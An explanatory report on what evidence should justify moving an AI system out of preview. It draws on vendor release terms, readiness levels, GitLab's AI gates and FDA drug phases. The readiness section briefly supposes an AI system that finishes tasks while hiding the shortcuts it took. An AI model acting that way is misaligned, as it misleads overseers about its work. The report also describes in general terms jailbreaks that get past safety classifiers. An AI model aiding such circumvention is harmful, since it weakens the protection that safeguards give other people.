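# What evidence should justify moving an AI system out of preview

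## What preview and general availability mean

A preview is a release stage in which an AI system's maker limits who may use it, what the maker guarantees about it, or both, and may still change or withdraw it. General availability is the stage at which any customer may use the system under the maker's ordinary terms. Software companies staged releases this way long before AI companies did, usually calling the early stages "alpha" and "beta", and AI companies adopted the practice and most of its vocabulary. Software companies had to decide whether a product worked well enough to sell. AI companies also have to decide whether a system is safe to release, because one that works very well can help someone break into a hospital's computers, and because nobody can tell from its code how it will behave in a situation its makers never tried.

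The core of such a system is a *model*, a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. Training produces billions of numbers, called the model's *weights*. The companies that build the most capable models, often called labs, test each one before release. Some tests look for dangerous abilities, and a lab's policy may set a *capability threshold*, a level of such ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Safeguards* are measures around and within a model that prevent, detect or limit harmful use or behaviour. A common one is a *classifier*, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those that look harmful. Classifiers block some harmless requests, each a *false positive*, and miss some harmful ones, sometimes because a user has found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. The lab reports its tests and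 its reasons for releasing the model in a *system card* or model card. Anthropic's card for its Claude Mythos Preview filled 244 pages, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

### What the makers promise at each stage

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all publish what customers can expect before and after general availability. Microsoft does so for Foundry, its catalogue of models for developers. OpenAI sets out notice periods in its developer documentation and covers previews in a clause of its *Service terms* (2026). Google has one set of definitions for the Gemini API, the interface through which developers build on its models, and another for Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses.

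| Service | Preview | General availability |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Weights, runtime and interface may change; at least 30 days' notice of retirement | Weights and interface fixed; retirement normally 18 months after launch, with at least 60 days' notice |
| OpenAI API | Offered "as-is", with no warranties; notice of retirement may be as short as two weeks | At least six months' notice, or three for specialised variants and image models |
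| Gemini API | Often tighter limits on use; at least two weeks' notice | The model "usually" does not change |
| Google Cloud | No guaranteed level of service and no commitment to technical support | Open to all customers, with a guaranteed level of service where one applies |

General availability mainly gives customers more time before a product is retired and a product that stays the same. On Foundry, a preview model's earliest retirement date is typically 90 days after launch. When Microsoft retires the model, it either moves customers to a replacement or switches the model off. Google Cloud's deprecation policy, which governs how it retires products, doesn't cover products that haven't reached general availability. OpenAI normally covers its business customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, but not for previews.

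Providers disagree about whether customers should use previews in production. Google allows production use of Gemini previews, while Google Cloud intends its previews for test environments unless it states otherwise. Microsoft advises against production use, and OpenAI advises against it for critical work unless the customer can migrate at short notice.

None of these definitions includes a test that a model must pass to leave preview. In its guide to preview models in its office products, Microsoft describes generally available models as having "established reliability, support, and performance", but it gives no measure of reliability and no value that a model has to reach. The definitions cover what the maker owes customers once a model becomes generally available, but not what the maker has to know about the model before then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman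 and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on what they disclose, and it has separate indicators for the stages of a model's release and for risk thresholds. A company could satisfy both indicators without connecting its thresholds to its release stages.

### Two meanings of one word

So far "preview" has meant a commercial preview, in which the maker warns that the product may change, fail or disappear, which suggests that it may not be good enough yet. The word can also mean a *restricted preview*, in which only chosen organisations get the system, usually because other people might use its capabilities to do harm. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

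A model can carry either warning without the other, and Google's catalogue has examples of both. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, in September 2026 the company made Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version of a general model adapted for security work, generally available "behind an allowlist", meaning only to customers it had approved. In October it did the same with Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive, this time through a scheme for trusted defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Access is restricted because, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the abilities that let a defender find and fix a flaw become a threat "in the wrong hands". So these models are finished products with production terms, but most customers cannot use them. The label fits poorly with Google Cloud's own definition, under which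 generally available products are open to all customers.

Google promised little about the stability or future of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, yet its users ranged from app developers to hobbyists writing fiction.

The label can also depend on who is selling the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Microsoft lists the same model as an optional preview in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, where a customer's administrator must turn it on. Microsoft keeps it off by default because the provider retains customers' data, which has little to do with the model's maturity. Microsoft cautions that "preview" describes a model's readiness for release and not, by itself, how the model handles data.

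A system is generally available in the full sense only once both limits are lifted, and the evidence for lifting one does little to justify lifting the other. A lab would learn a good deal about uptime from six months of stable service to approved banks, but very little about what a criminal could do with the same model. A restricted preview can also end with the public getting a more heavily safeguarded version while vetted users keep the existing one. Some labs do this through *trusted access*, a standing programme that gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public version. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026, for instance, describes two tiers of a programme called Daybreak, both for approved security defenders.

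### Previews that end without general availability

A preview often leads to general availability. Google, for example, put Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite into preview on 3 March 2026, made it generally available on 7 May and shut down the preview version on 25 May.

Google never made Gemini 3 Pro generally available. It launched the model as a preview on 18 November 2025 and released a successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 19 February 2026. A week later it announced that the older model would shut down on 9 March, and on that day, 111 days after the launch, it pointed the old name at the new model. Google still listed the successor as a preview in mid-2026. In a reply to *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, the notice on Google's developer forum, one user pointed out that eleven days was less than the two weeks' notice Google promises for previews, and asked for a delay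 until at least 12 March. Google's changelog still gives 9 March as the shutdown date.

Other models skip the public preview. Gemini 4 Argon, at its launch the most capable model Google had released, first appears in the changelog on 13 October 2026, already generally available. Generally available models can also be short-lived. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as generally available on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October, eight weeks later, it was sending all requests for that model to a newer one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview lasted about twice as long. Google will redirect requests for Argon on 15 December, nine weeks after its release, according to the copy of Google's changelog in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

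With product cycles this short, the label is weak evidence of how much a maker knows about a model. A maker may end a preview because a better model is ready, regardless of what the preview revealed, and may make a model generally available without any public trial.

### What changes at the transition

Leaving preview still matters because it changes the conditions in which the system runs. The most obvious change is the number of users. A restricted preview may involve a handful of organisations, while Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years. Rare faults are more likely to appear with more use. If a model makes a serious error once in a million requests, the error will probably never appear in a preview that handles fifty thousand requests, but it will appear about five times a day in a service that handles five million daily.

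The variety of users matters as much as their number. When Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one user complained on the forum that the successor was much worse in Japanese, and others that it was worse at fiction and humour. These anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post do not establish that the newer model was worse overall, but they show how many different things people want from one model. A small group of testers chosen for one kind of work would not have raised most of them.

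Ending a restricted preview also exposes a system to hostile users. A company that picks its preview customers can check who they are, write contracts with them and cut off anyone who misbehaves. Once the system is open to everyone, some users will try to get past its safeguards, and they can share whatever works. A commercial preview that anyone can join has hostile users from its first day, so its safeguards need to be ready when the preview starts, and later relabelling it as generally available adds little to that danger.

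Businesses also come to depend on the system, sometimes earlier than the maker advises. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer said that a preview model was already the "core decision-making criterion" of its production system, and that even minor changes in its output would put the whole system at serious risk. General availability encourages many more customers to depend on a model, and each one that does makes it harder for the maker to change or withdraw the model later, including for safety reasons.

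How far a maker can undo a release depends mainly on where the weights are. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises two earlier ideas. Solaiman described release as a gradient, running from a fully closed model through staged and hosted access to downloadable weights and full openness, with the developer giving up some control at each step. Shevlane gave the name *structured access* to letting people use a model only through an interface the developer runs, so that the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Most of the systems discussed so far work this way. Their makers can quickly tighten a classifier or turn the model off, and they keep that power after general availability. OpenAI can depart from its notice periods over safety or compliance concerns, and Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency. Withdrawal stops further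 use, but it does not recover dangerous instructions that a user has already copied or repair a computer system that someone has already attacked.

A developer cannot take back model weights once people have downloaded them, and this shaped the best-known early case of staged release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model that is very small by present standards. It published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (roughly, the numbers that make up the weights), and held back the largest out of concern that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Releasing the model in stages let OpenAI watch how people used a weaker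 version before it published a stronger one.

### Dividing the question

"Is it ready?" is too vague a question to settle with evidence. It contains four separate questions, and a system can do well on some and badly on others.

1. **Is the system reliable?** It should stay available under load and give answers of steady quality across the tasks and languages that customers bring to it. This is the question closest to ordinary software testing.
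2. **Does it behave as intended?** It should act honestly and keep within its instructions and permissions, above all when it carries out long tasks with little supervision. A system could finish every task on time and still hide the shortcuts it took, which would make it reliable and badly behaved.
3. **Do its safeguards hold?** They have to stop people who are working hard to defeat them, without blocking so many harmless requests that the product becomes useless. Good behaviour towards ordinary users is little evidence of this.
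4. **Is the remaining risk acceptable?** Tests can help to estimate what might still go wrong, how often and how badly. Whether the benefits justify it is a judgement, and somebody has to make it on behalf of people who may never use the system.

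## Readiness levels: how engineers decide that a technology is mature

Spacecraft engineers had to consider readiness early, because they can rarely repair a satellite after launch. NASA developed its technology readiness levels in 1974 so that it could buy technologies at different stages of development for large missions, according to *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, a guide from the British innovation network KTN. Other government agencies adopted the levels, partly to avoid building expensive programmes around parts that don't work yet. The US Government Accountability Office reported in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) that immature technologies had delayed programmes and raised their costs.

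### NASA's nine levels

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines a scale from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported basic principles. *Technology Readiness Level Definitions*, a copy of NASA's table, lists a peer-reviewed publication as the evidence for this level. At level 2, someone has proposed a use, but it is still speculative. Level 3 requires a proof of concept for the critical function, by analysis and experiment. Engineers then test components in a laboratory (level 4) and in a *relevant environment* (level 5), which reproduces the conditions that matter for the intended use. For example, a vacuum chamber can stand in for space.

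From level 6 upwards, engineers test the whole system. To reach level 6, they must show that a representative prototype works in a relevant environment, such as a high-fidelity laboratory or a simulated operation. Level 7 requires a prototype at or near the planned design, working in the *operational environment*, the real setting where the system will do its job. *Appendix C*, from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives a prototype flown in a testbed aircraft as an example of level 7, and calls each of these two levels a "major step up".

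At level 8 the system is in its final form. An older set of NASA definitions, reprinted by the National Academies, describes this as the end of development, with the system fully integrated with operational hardware and software and most of the user and training documents written. Level 9 requires the finished product to have worked in an actual mission, so further testing alone cannot move a system from level 8 to level 9. A later NASA table, also reprinted by the National Academies, lists the required evidence as the documented results of that mission.

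To move up a level, a project must pass a *gate*, a point where it may proceed only if reviewers have examined and accepted the required evidence. NASA's definitions specify the kind of evidence, but each mission sets its own pass mark, because a thermometer and a landing engine must meet different standards to count as working.

### A version for machine learning

The best-developed adaptation to AI comes from Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*. They thought NASA's full process was excessive for most AI projects, but that AI teams were far too hasty. They describe a typical team as taking an existing model, training it a little further on its own data and deploying it, skipping levels 5 to 7. Their scale adds a level 0 for pure theory, which none of the other adapted scales summarised in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness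 Levels* (2022) has.

| Level | Work and evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Ideas with sound mathematics; data optional | The head of the research team alone |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on particular properties of the model, with sample or synthetic data | Fellow researchers, for scientific rigour |
| 2. Proof of principle | Trials in simulated settings; a list of requirements, each with a way to check it | Whether reproducible results support the earlier research claims |
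| 3. System development | Cleaner prototype code, with tests | Engineers and applied AI staff join the panel |
| 4. Proof of concept | Trials on real, representative data for a possible application | Usefulness, data quality, privacy and security |
| 5. Capability | Handover from researchers to a mixed product team | Whether the team has completed every research check; agreement on product requirements |
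| 6. Application | Product-quality code; tests with adversarial inputs and data from new sources | Code quality, ethics and legal compliance |
| 7. Integration | Tests of critical scenarios in the production system; a fixed "golden" dataset for comparing successive models | Data pipelines and test suites |
| 8. Mission-ready | Final form under expected conditions; trials on live traffic | Every requirement, before a panel drawn from all stakeholders, who decide whether to deploy |
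| 9. Deployment | Monitoring of data and performance | Owners and other stakeholders, at regular intervals |

The live trials at level 8 include *shadow mode*, in which the new model processes real requests but nobody acts on its answers, and *canary tests*, in which a small share of users gets the new version first. Lavin and colleagues want these trials because they think problems with real-world data are nearly impossible to anticipate. For example, a supplier may change a file format, or customers may start behaving differently.

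A document called a TRL Card accompanies the project through every level. It lists the owners and reviewers, the versions of the code, model and data, and information that developers usually leave unwritten, such as the model's assumptions, the biases in its data and the unusual cases it handles badly. Each technical or product requirement also gets a risk score, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the component's importance on a scale of 1 to 10. A component of importance 8 with a one-in-ten chance of failing scores 0.8. The system's overall level is that of its least mature part.

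A component can also return to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a *switchback*, and it then has to pass the reviews again on its way back up. A team might do this after finding that its vision algorithm works only with a better camera than the product will have. Other switchbacks are compulsory. A team that changes any component of a deployed system has to take it back to level 7 or earlier.

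One of the paper's cases covers nearly the whole scale. In 2010 NASA set up a project to watch for meteors with hundreds of ordinary security cameras. Scientists collected the hard disks, calculated the path of each streak of light by hand and decided whether it was a meteor. In 2017 the Frontier Development Lab, an AI research programme for NASA and the European Space Agency, set out to automate the work.

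The team began at level 1 by studying sources of light at night other than meteors, including satellites, clouds, the tail lights of planes and the eyes of cats looking into the cameras. At levels 2 and 3 it built a rough version of the whole pipeline, from video to classification, for reviewers to criticise. At level 4 it trained models on real recordings, and a panel of AI researchers, engineers, astronomers and product managers helped it deal with imbalance in the data. For level 5 it built a public website where people could view the previous night's meteors and check the model's classifications. The daily feedback led to a new training technique at level 6, and at level 7 the team integrated the model into camera software that other organisations had started years earlier.

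At level 8, the team tried a method for learning from a decade of unlabelled recordings. It slightly improved scores on the deployment tests, but the team moved it back to level 7 for the next version so that the rest of the system could go ahead. At level 9, the deployed model still needs monitoring because it can mistake fireflies in Australia and New Zealand for meteors, and scientists check its lowest-confidence detections. The camera network has since grown sixfold and discovered ten new meteor showers.

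This is decent evidence that a team can follow the process and produce something useful. It is weaker evidence that the process made the difference, because Lavin and colleagues don't compare the team with a similar one that worked without it, and some of them belong to the lab that ran the project. The task was also an easy test, because the model answers one question, an expert can check the answer, mistakes do little harm, and nobody benefits from tricking the model into classifying a plane as a meteor.

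### Where a preview sits on the scale

Suppose a lab offers a general assistant as a commercial preview that anyone can join. Real customers use it for real work, so it is past the simulated settings of level 6 on NASA's scale. The lab may still change it, so it isn't in its final form, which puts it at level 7. On the machine-learning scale, it has passed level 7 and is in level 8 testing, since a preview is in effect a large canary test.

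To complete level 8, the lab would first freeze the version it means to sell: the weights, the standing instructions, the classifiers and any tools the assistant can operate. If it changed the model halfway through the preview, the earlier weeks of use would be evidence about a different system. It would then present a result for each written requirement to a panel that included the people responsible for security and customer support as well as the developers. It would also need working monitoring before launch to detect whether answers got worse. Level 9 on NASA's scale would require a documented record of the frozen version in ordinary service, which the lab can collect only after release.

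The least-mature-part rule applies to the whole assistant, which is a model plus the safeguards and tools around it. If the model is at level 8 but a classifier that the release depends on has only reached proof of concept, the assistant is at level 4. Some restricted previews therefore make sense, because the maker can give a capable model to trusted customers while it develops the safeguards needed for wider release.

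### GitLab's test for AI features

Neither scale supplies an *acceptance criterion*, a measure with a value, fixed in advance, that a system must meet to pass a gate. GitLab, which makes software for writing and managing code, has published several. Its stages are experiment, beta and general availability, and its *Support for features in different stages of development* describes beta as a possible equivalent of "Public Preview". Denomas' *UX maturity requirements for AI-assisted features* preserves a full copy of GitLab's user experience requirements for AI features.

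| Question | Experiment | Beta | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the team understand the users' problem? | Assumptions are enough | Some evidence | Evidence only, or no high-risk assumptions left |
| Can people use the feature? | No test required | 5 internal users; average task pass rate above 80%; grade C | 5 external users and an expert evaluator; average task pass rate above 80%; grade B |
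| Does it succeed? | No data yet | Team meets its own quality goals | Team meets its own quality goals |
| Does it follow design standards? | Optional | Optional | Required, with any deviation justified |

A proposal template hosted on GitLab has the same pass rate and grade for general availability. As an example of a team's own goals, the requirements describe a feature whose suggestions must be accurate 50% of the time in beta and 90% at general availability. The team chose 90% because users said in interviews that they would need that accuracy before they trusted the feature.

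These are real gates, but five people are too few to establish a pass rate. If each person attempts one task, "above 80%" means all five must succeed, and a feature that works for only 70% of users would still pass about one time in six. Tests this small are good for finding obvious problems but poor for estimating how often a feature fails.

GitLab later asked for more evidence where mistakes could do more harm. McCaslin's revision of GitLab's page, *Document AI Feature Model Output Quality Validation*, did not raise the requirements for features with low risk and strong evidence of quality, which need no evaluation dataset. A high-risk feature with equally strong evidence needs at least 500 test evaluations aimed at the risks, several sessions with at least ten external users each, and explicit approval from leadership. If the risk is high and the evidence weak, the team should not proceed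 until it knows more. The revised summary raises the number of users at each stage from five to six and gives no pass rate or grade.

The most precise criteria apply to a single feature. GitLab's *Rollout plan AI builder Beta release*, from early 2026, covers a tool that writes the configuration files GitLab uses to build and test code. To enter beta, the tool had to produce valid, runnable files at least 95% of the time and go two weeks without a serious incident. To leave beta, it had to maintain that 95%, go four weeks without a serious incident, raise the share of projects that set up a first pipeline by at least 20% against comparable projects without AI, and cut the median time to do so by at least 20%. GitLab could set such exact criteria in large part because a computer can check whether a configuration file runs.

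For other features, GitLab is more hesitant. Its *AI Evaluation Guidelines* suggests thresholds such as 85% accuracy, but says that a team may need users' feedback before it can set a threshold for a new kind of measure. A beta can then help to set the threshold as well as test the feature against it. This is reasonable for a coding aid, but a team that sets its threshold after seeing the results can easily choose one that the feature has already met.

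GitLab also has a non-numerical rule. Before a feature becomes generally available, its team must imagine each known risk coming true after release. If GitLab would then declare an incident and rush out a fix, the feature isn't ready. Company executives can approve exceptions, but they must document that they accept the risk. This rule would probably be the easiest of GitLab's criteria to apply to a frontier assistant, because it works for any fault the maker already knows about, though not for unknown ones.

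### How well the levels fit a general assistant

The upper levels require engineers to know the conditions in which a system will operate. An aircraft engineer can list the temperatures, loads and vibrations that a part will face, test it across that range and say what lies outside it. No such list exists for a general assistant. The same model may draft a tenancy complaint, suggest a drug dose and delete files on a company's server, for people writing in dozens of languages. Level 8 requires a system to work under "expected conditions", which for an assistant include almost anything a person might type. A lab can show that its assistant worked in the situations it sampled, but not that those situations represent the full range of use, because nobody has defined that range.

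Deliberate misuse is a separate problem because a system can cause harm while working exactly as built. Lavin and colleagues do consider attackers, including people who corrupt a model's training data or try to find out whose records it contains, but those attackers make the system malfunction or leak. When a criminal uses an assistant to write working attack code, a more mature assistant is more useful to him. The risk score also leaves out this kind of harm unless somebody has written "refuses this request" into the requirements, because it starts from the probability that a component fails.

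Frequent new versions leave little time to build up a record of operation. If any change returns a deployed system to level 7, a new set of weights certainly does, and Google was sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a newer model eight weeks after release. A lab doesn't have to start over completely, because it can keep its monitoring, golden dataset and servers, and can rerun its old tests on a new model in days. But it can't assume that a classifier tuned to the old model's answers will work as well on the new one's.

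The natural reply is to assign the assistant a separate level for each use. Lavin and colleagues describe something close to this in one of their projects, which developed a method for spotting abnormal images, both to find defects in metal surfaces and to examine brain tissue. At level 6, the factory version progressed steadily, while work on the medical version split, with some of the team doing further research with clinicians.

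Readiness levels become more concrete when they are applied to a specific use, such as a medical treatment. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* rates studies of AI for a treatment in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. A system tested only on past patients' data gets level 4. Level 5 requires a prototype that clinicians can use or a trial in shadow mode, and level 6 requires data collected from new patients under a stated protocol. Level 7 is a pilot, level 8 is routine use in an institution, and level 9 is adoption at several centres or clearance by a regulator. Two reviewers rated each study independently and chose the lower level when a report left them unsure between two.

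Rating each use this way would tell customers much more than the word "preview" does, but it would be expensive. A lab that rated twenty uses and replaced its model every eight weeks would have to do about 130 assessments a year, and twenty uses is a tiny fraction of what people do with an assistant. Customers could do some of the assessment themselves. A hospital that wants an assistant to write discharge summaries can test it on that task, and probably should, whatever testing the maker has done.

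An AI assistant could be at readiness level 9 for summarising email and level 4 for advising on drug doses, but the public would reach both uses through the same text box. Drug regulators also approve medicines for specific uses, after phased trials, but pharmacies restrict access to prescription medicines. The maker of an assistant can block the immature uses, which requires a classifier that recognises them reliably, or release the whole assistant with a warning and accept that people will still ask about doses.

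## Drug approval: what each phase of testing must show

In the United States, a company has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people and again before it sells the drug. In between, it runs three phases of trials, each usually with more people than the last. These phases are a closer match for an AI preview than readiness levels are. Readiness levels track how closely a test resembles real working conditions, while drug phases also limit how many people a company may put at risk, given what it knows so far.

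The company first submits an *investigational new drug* application. According to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, the application must include animal results, manufacturing details, a plan for each trial and any earlier data from humans. A team of FDA specialists has 30 days to review it and can impose a *clinical hold*, which delays or stops the trial, if volunteers would face unreasonable risk or if the company has given the FDA too little information about the risk. Holds are rare, and the FDA more often suggests improvements and lets the trial go ahead.

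| Stage | Question | People and time | Share that pass | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to test | Is a first trial in humans reasonably safe? | No patients; 30 days | Nearly all | FDA |
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | 20 to 100; several months | About 70% | Company |
| Phase 2 | Are there signs that it works in patients, and what else does it do to them? | Up to several hundred; months to two years | About 33% | Company, usually after meeting the FDA |
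| Phase 3 | Does it benefit a particular group of patients, and what are the less common side effects? | 300 to 3,000; one to four years | 25–30% | Company, which chooses whether to apply for approval |
| Review | Does it work, and do the benefits outweigh the risks? | No new patients | About 85% | FDA |
| Phase 4 | What appears in wider use? | Several thousand | No pass mark | FDA, which can require more studies or withdraw approval |

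The pass rates for the three phases are the FDA's, and they imply that about six in every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Biotech Unveiled's *What Are The Odds A Drug Will Make It?* gives rates of 63%, 30% and 58%, from an industry study of the years 2006 to 2015, which imply about eleven in every hundred. The 85% for review comes from the same study. The two sets of figures differ widely on phase 3, but in both, about two thirds of the drugs that enter phase 2 go no further, even though they had already looked promising in animals and tolerable in people.

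The testing phases do stop some drugs from advancing. It is much harder to find an AI preview that ended because the system failed a test its maker had announced beforehand. Google, for example, shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it had a newer model.

### One trial or two

The FDA can approve a drug only if there is *substantial evidence* that it works. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) reprints the legal definition, which requires evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug does what its maker claims when used as its label directs. A well-controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. Normally the researchers assign patients at random, hide who is in which group, and choose the main outcome and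 the method of analysis in advance. Without these safeguards, they could mistake natural recovery, the placebo effect or the influence of their own hopes for an effect of the drug.

A lab that asks preview users whether they like its new assistant has none of these protections. It could get most of them with little effort by randomly assigning users to the old or new model without telling them which. It could also write down beforehand what result would count as a failure. GitLab's teams may set a threshold after seeing users' feedback, which would not meet the FDA's standard.

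For decades the FDA normally expected two such trials. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one would now be enough by default, if the company also had confirmatory evidence, such as knowledge of how the drug acts in the body or results from related drugs. Makary was then the agency's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. The FDA followed in June with the draft guidance that contains the definition above. The law has allowed approval on one trial since 1997. The law firm Arnold & Porter concludes in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the draft does not change the law but may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial.

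As of early December the guidance was still a draft, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, and the FDA's public guide still tells companies they need two large controlled trials. Lawyers interviewed for STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* were unsure whether the agency could drop the two-trial standard altogether. Practice had changed long before the policy, with Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, finding that from 2017 new approvals were most often based on one study.

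The main reason to require a second trial is that a useless drug can pass one by luck. A trial normally counts as a success if a useless drug would do that well by luck no more than 2.5% of the time, or 250 times in 10,000. A useless drug would pass two trials by luck only about 6 times in 10,000. How much this matters depends on what share of the drugs tested are useless. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial each, 90 working drugs pass and so do about 22 useless ones, so about a fifth of the successes are false. With two trials each, 81 working drugs pass and, on average, fewer than one useless one. But if 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, one trial each would produce 450 true successes and about 12 false ones, so less than 3% of the successes would be false.

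Prasad and Makary argue in effect that one trial is now usually enough, because scientists usually understand what a drug does before they test it on thousands of people. Patricia Zettler, an expert on FDA law at Ohio State University, told STAT that critics thought the FDA approved drugs on one trial too often even when this was the exception. In September the leaders of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the FDA's European counterpart, argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". The FDA acknowledges in its own draft that one trial at the usual threshold may let through too many false positives when scientists understand the disease and the drug poorly.

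A lab's claim that its safeguards work is probably closer to that last situation, because nobody understands the inside of a large model as well as pharmacologists understand a typical new drug. By the FDA's reasoning, labs should want more than one study. According to the draft, two trials of different design may be more persuasive than two identical ones, because repeating a trial exactly can repeat its flaws. For a lab, this would mean having a second team attack the safeguards with its own methods instead of running the first team's prompts again.

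### How many people must take the drug first

Besides proof that a drug works, the FDA needs evidence that its benefits outweigh its harms. A trial big enough to show a benefit can be too small to reveal a dangerous side effect. In the 1990s regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a guideline, ICH E1, for how many people should take a drug before approval. It covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that don't threaten life. The European version is the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995).

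Under the guideline, about 1,500 people in total should have taken the drug, including those who took it only briefly. Between 300 and 600 should have taken it for six months, because most side effects first appear within the first few months. 100 people should have taken it for at least a year, in case some harms appear late or get worse with time. If none of those 100 has a serious side effect, that counts under the guideline as reasonable assurance that the true rate over a year is no higher than 3%.

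The 3% comes from a calculation that statisticians call the *rule of three*. Suppose a drug seriously harms each patient with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that *n* patients take it. The chance that none of them comes to harm is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%, since with any higher rate a clean record would be less likely still:

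(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3, and:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 100 patients the bound is 3%, with 600 it is 0.5%, and with 1,500 it is 0.2%. A clean record in 1,500 people therefore rules out only harms more common than about one in 500. A harm that strikes one patient in 1,000 would go unseen in a group that size 22% of the time, and one that strikes one in 10,000 would go unseen 86% of the time. If a million people then took the drug, the rarer harm would strike about a hundred of them. Under the guideline, trials aren't expected to characterise harms rarer than one in 1,000. Companies and regulators have to find those after approval, which is one purpose of phase 4.

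The rule works only if the trial has seen no cases of the harm and doctors could recognise a case as caused by the drug. It doesn't help with heart attacks, for example, because some patients will have them without the drug, and only a control group can show whether the drug causes more. The rule also assumes that patients come to harm independently of one another and that later patients will resemble those in the trial. The same arithmetic applies to the requests a model handles during a preview, though the assumptions are harder to defend there.

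An AI company can find 1,500 users in minutes, so it could easily meet the first of the guideline's numbers. The figure of a hundred people followed for a year would be harder to meet. If an assistant slowly makes people dependent on it, or worse at their own jobs, adding users won't reveal this any sooner, and a model that its maker replaces after eight weeks will never have a user with a year's exposure. A lab could follow users across successive models, but it would then be studying the product line and would learn little about any one model.

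The guideline also calls for more safety data when a drug's benefit is small or reaches only a fraction of the people who take it. AI labs could adopt the same standard. A routine upgrade would then need more evidence of safety than a breakthrough, because a model only slightly better than the one already on sale offers little benefit to weigh against unmeasured risks.

### Ways around the full sequence

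Some patients will die before phase 3 ends. Under *expanded access*, the FDA lets people with a serious disease take an unapproved drug outside a trial if no comparable treatment exists, the possible benefit justifies the risk, and supplying the drug won't interfere with the trials. The maker also has to agree to provide it. The FDA may allow this for a single patient or a large group.

The nearest AI equivalent of expanded access is a restricted preview such as Claude Mythos Preview. Both give people with a pressing need early use of a product that isn't ready for everyone. But expanded access is limited mainly because the drug may hurt the patient, who can accept that risk, whereas Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because its users could hurt other people. Both routes produce rather poor evidence for general release. Expanded-access patients are often sicker than the people who would take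 the drug later, and doctors have no control group to compare them with. Customers in a restricted preview are a lower-risk group than later users, since the maker has picked people it trusts.

*Accelerated approval* lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that is expected to predict a benefit to patients but is not itself a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in further trials. Prasad and Makary give the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts. Imatinib later reduced deaths so much that the drop is visible in national cancer statistics.

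In a worse case, the FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. Results from a larger trial, reported in 2019, showed that it did not work, and the FDA withdrew approval in 2023. For twelve years, pregnant women could receive a drug with no confirmed benefit, including four years when the best available evidence was against it.

An AI benchmark is also a surrogate endpoint. A lab measures how often its model refuses dangerous test questions because it hopes this predicts how often the model will help someone do harm. A public preview could work like accelerated approval if, at launch, the lab named a study to confirm its test results and a date for withdrawing the model if the study failed. The commercial previews described earlier have notice periods for retirement but no such study. Makena is a reason to fix the date in advance,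 because once people rely on a product, its maker will resist withdrawing it.

The third route, *restricted distribution*, applies to a drug that has passed all its tests but is still dangerous if used carelessly. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors and pharmacies registered and that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests. Since 2007 the FDA has had explicit legal power to require similar restrictions for any drug that needs them.

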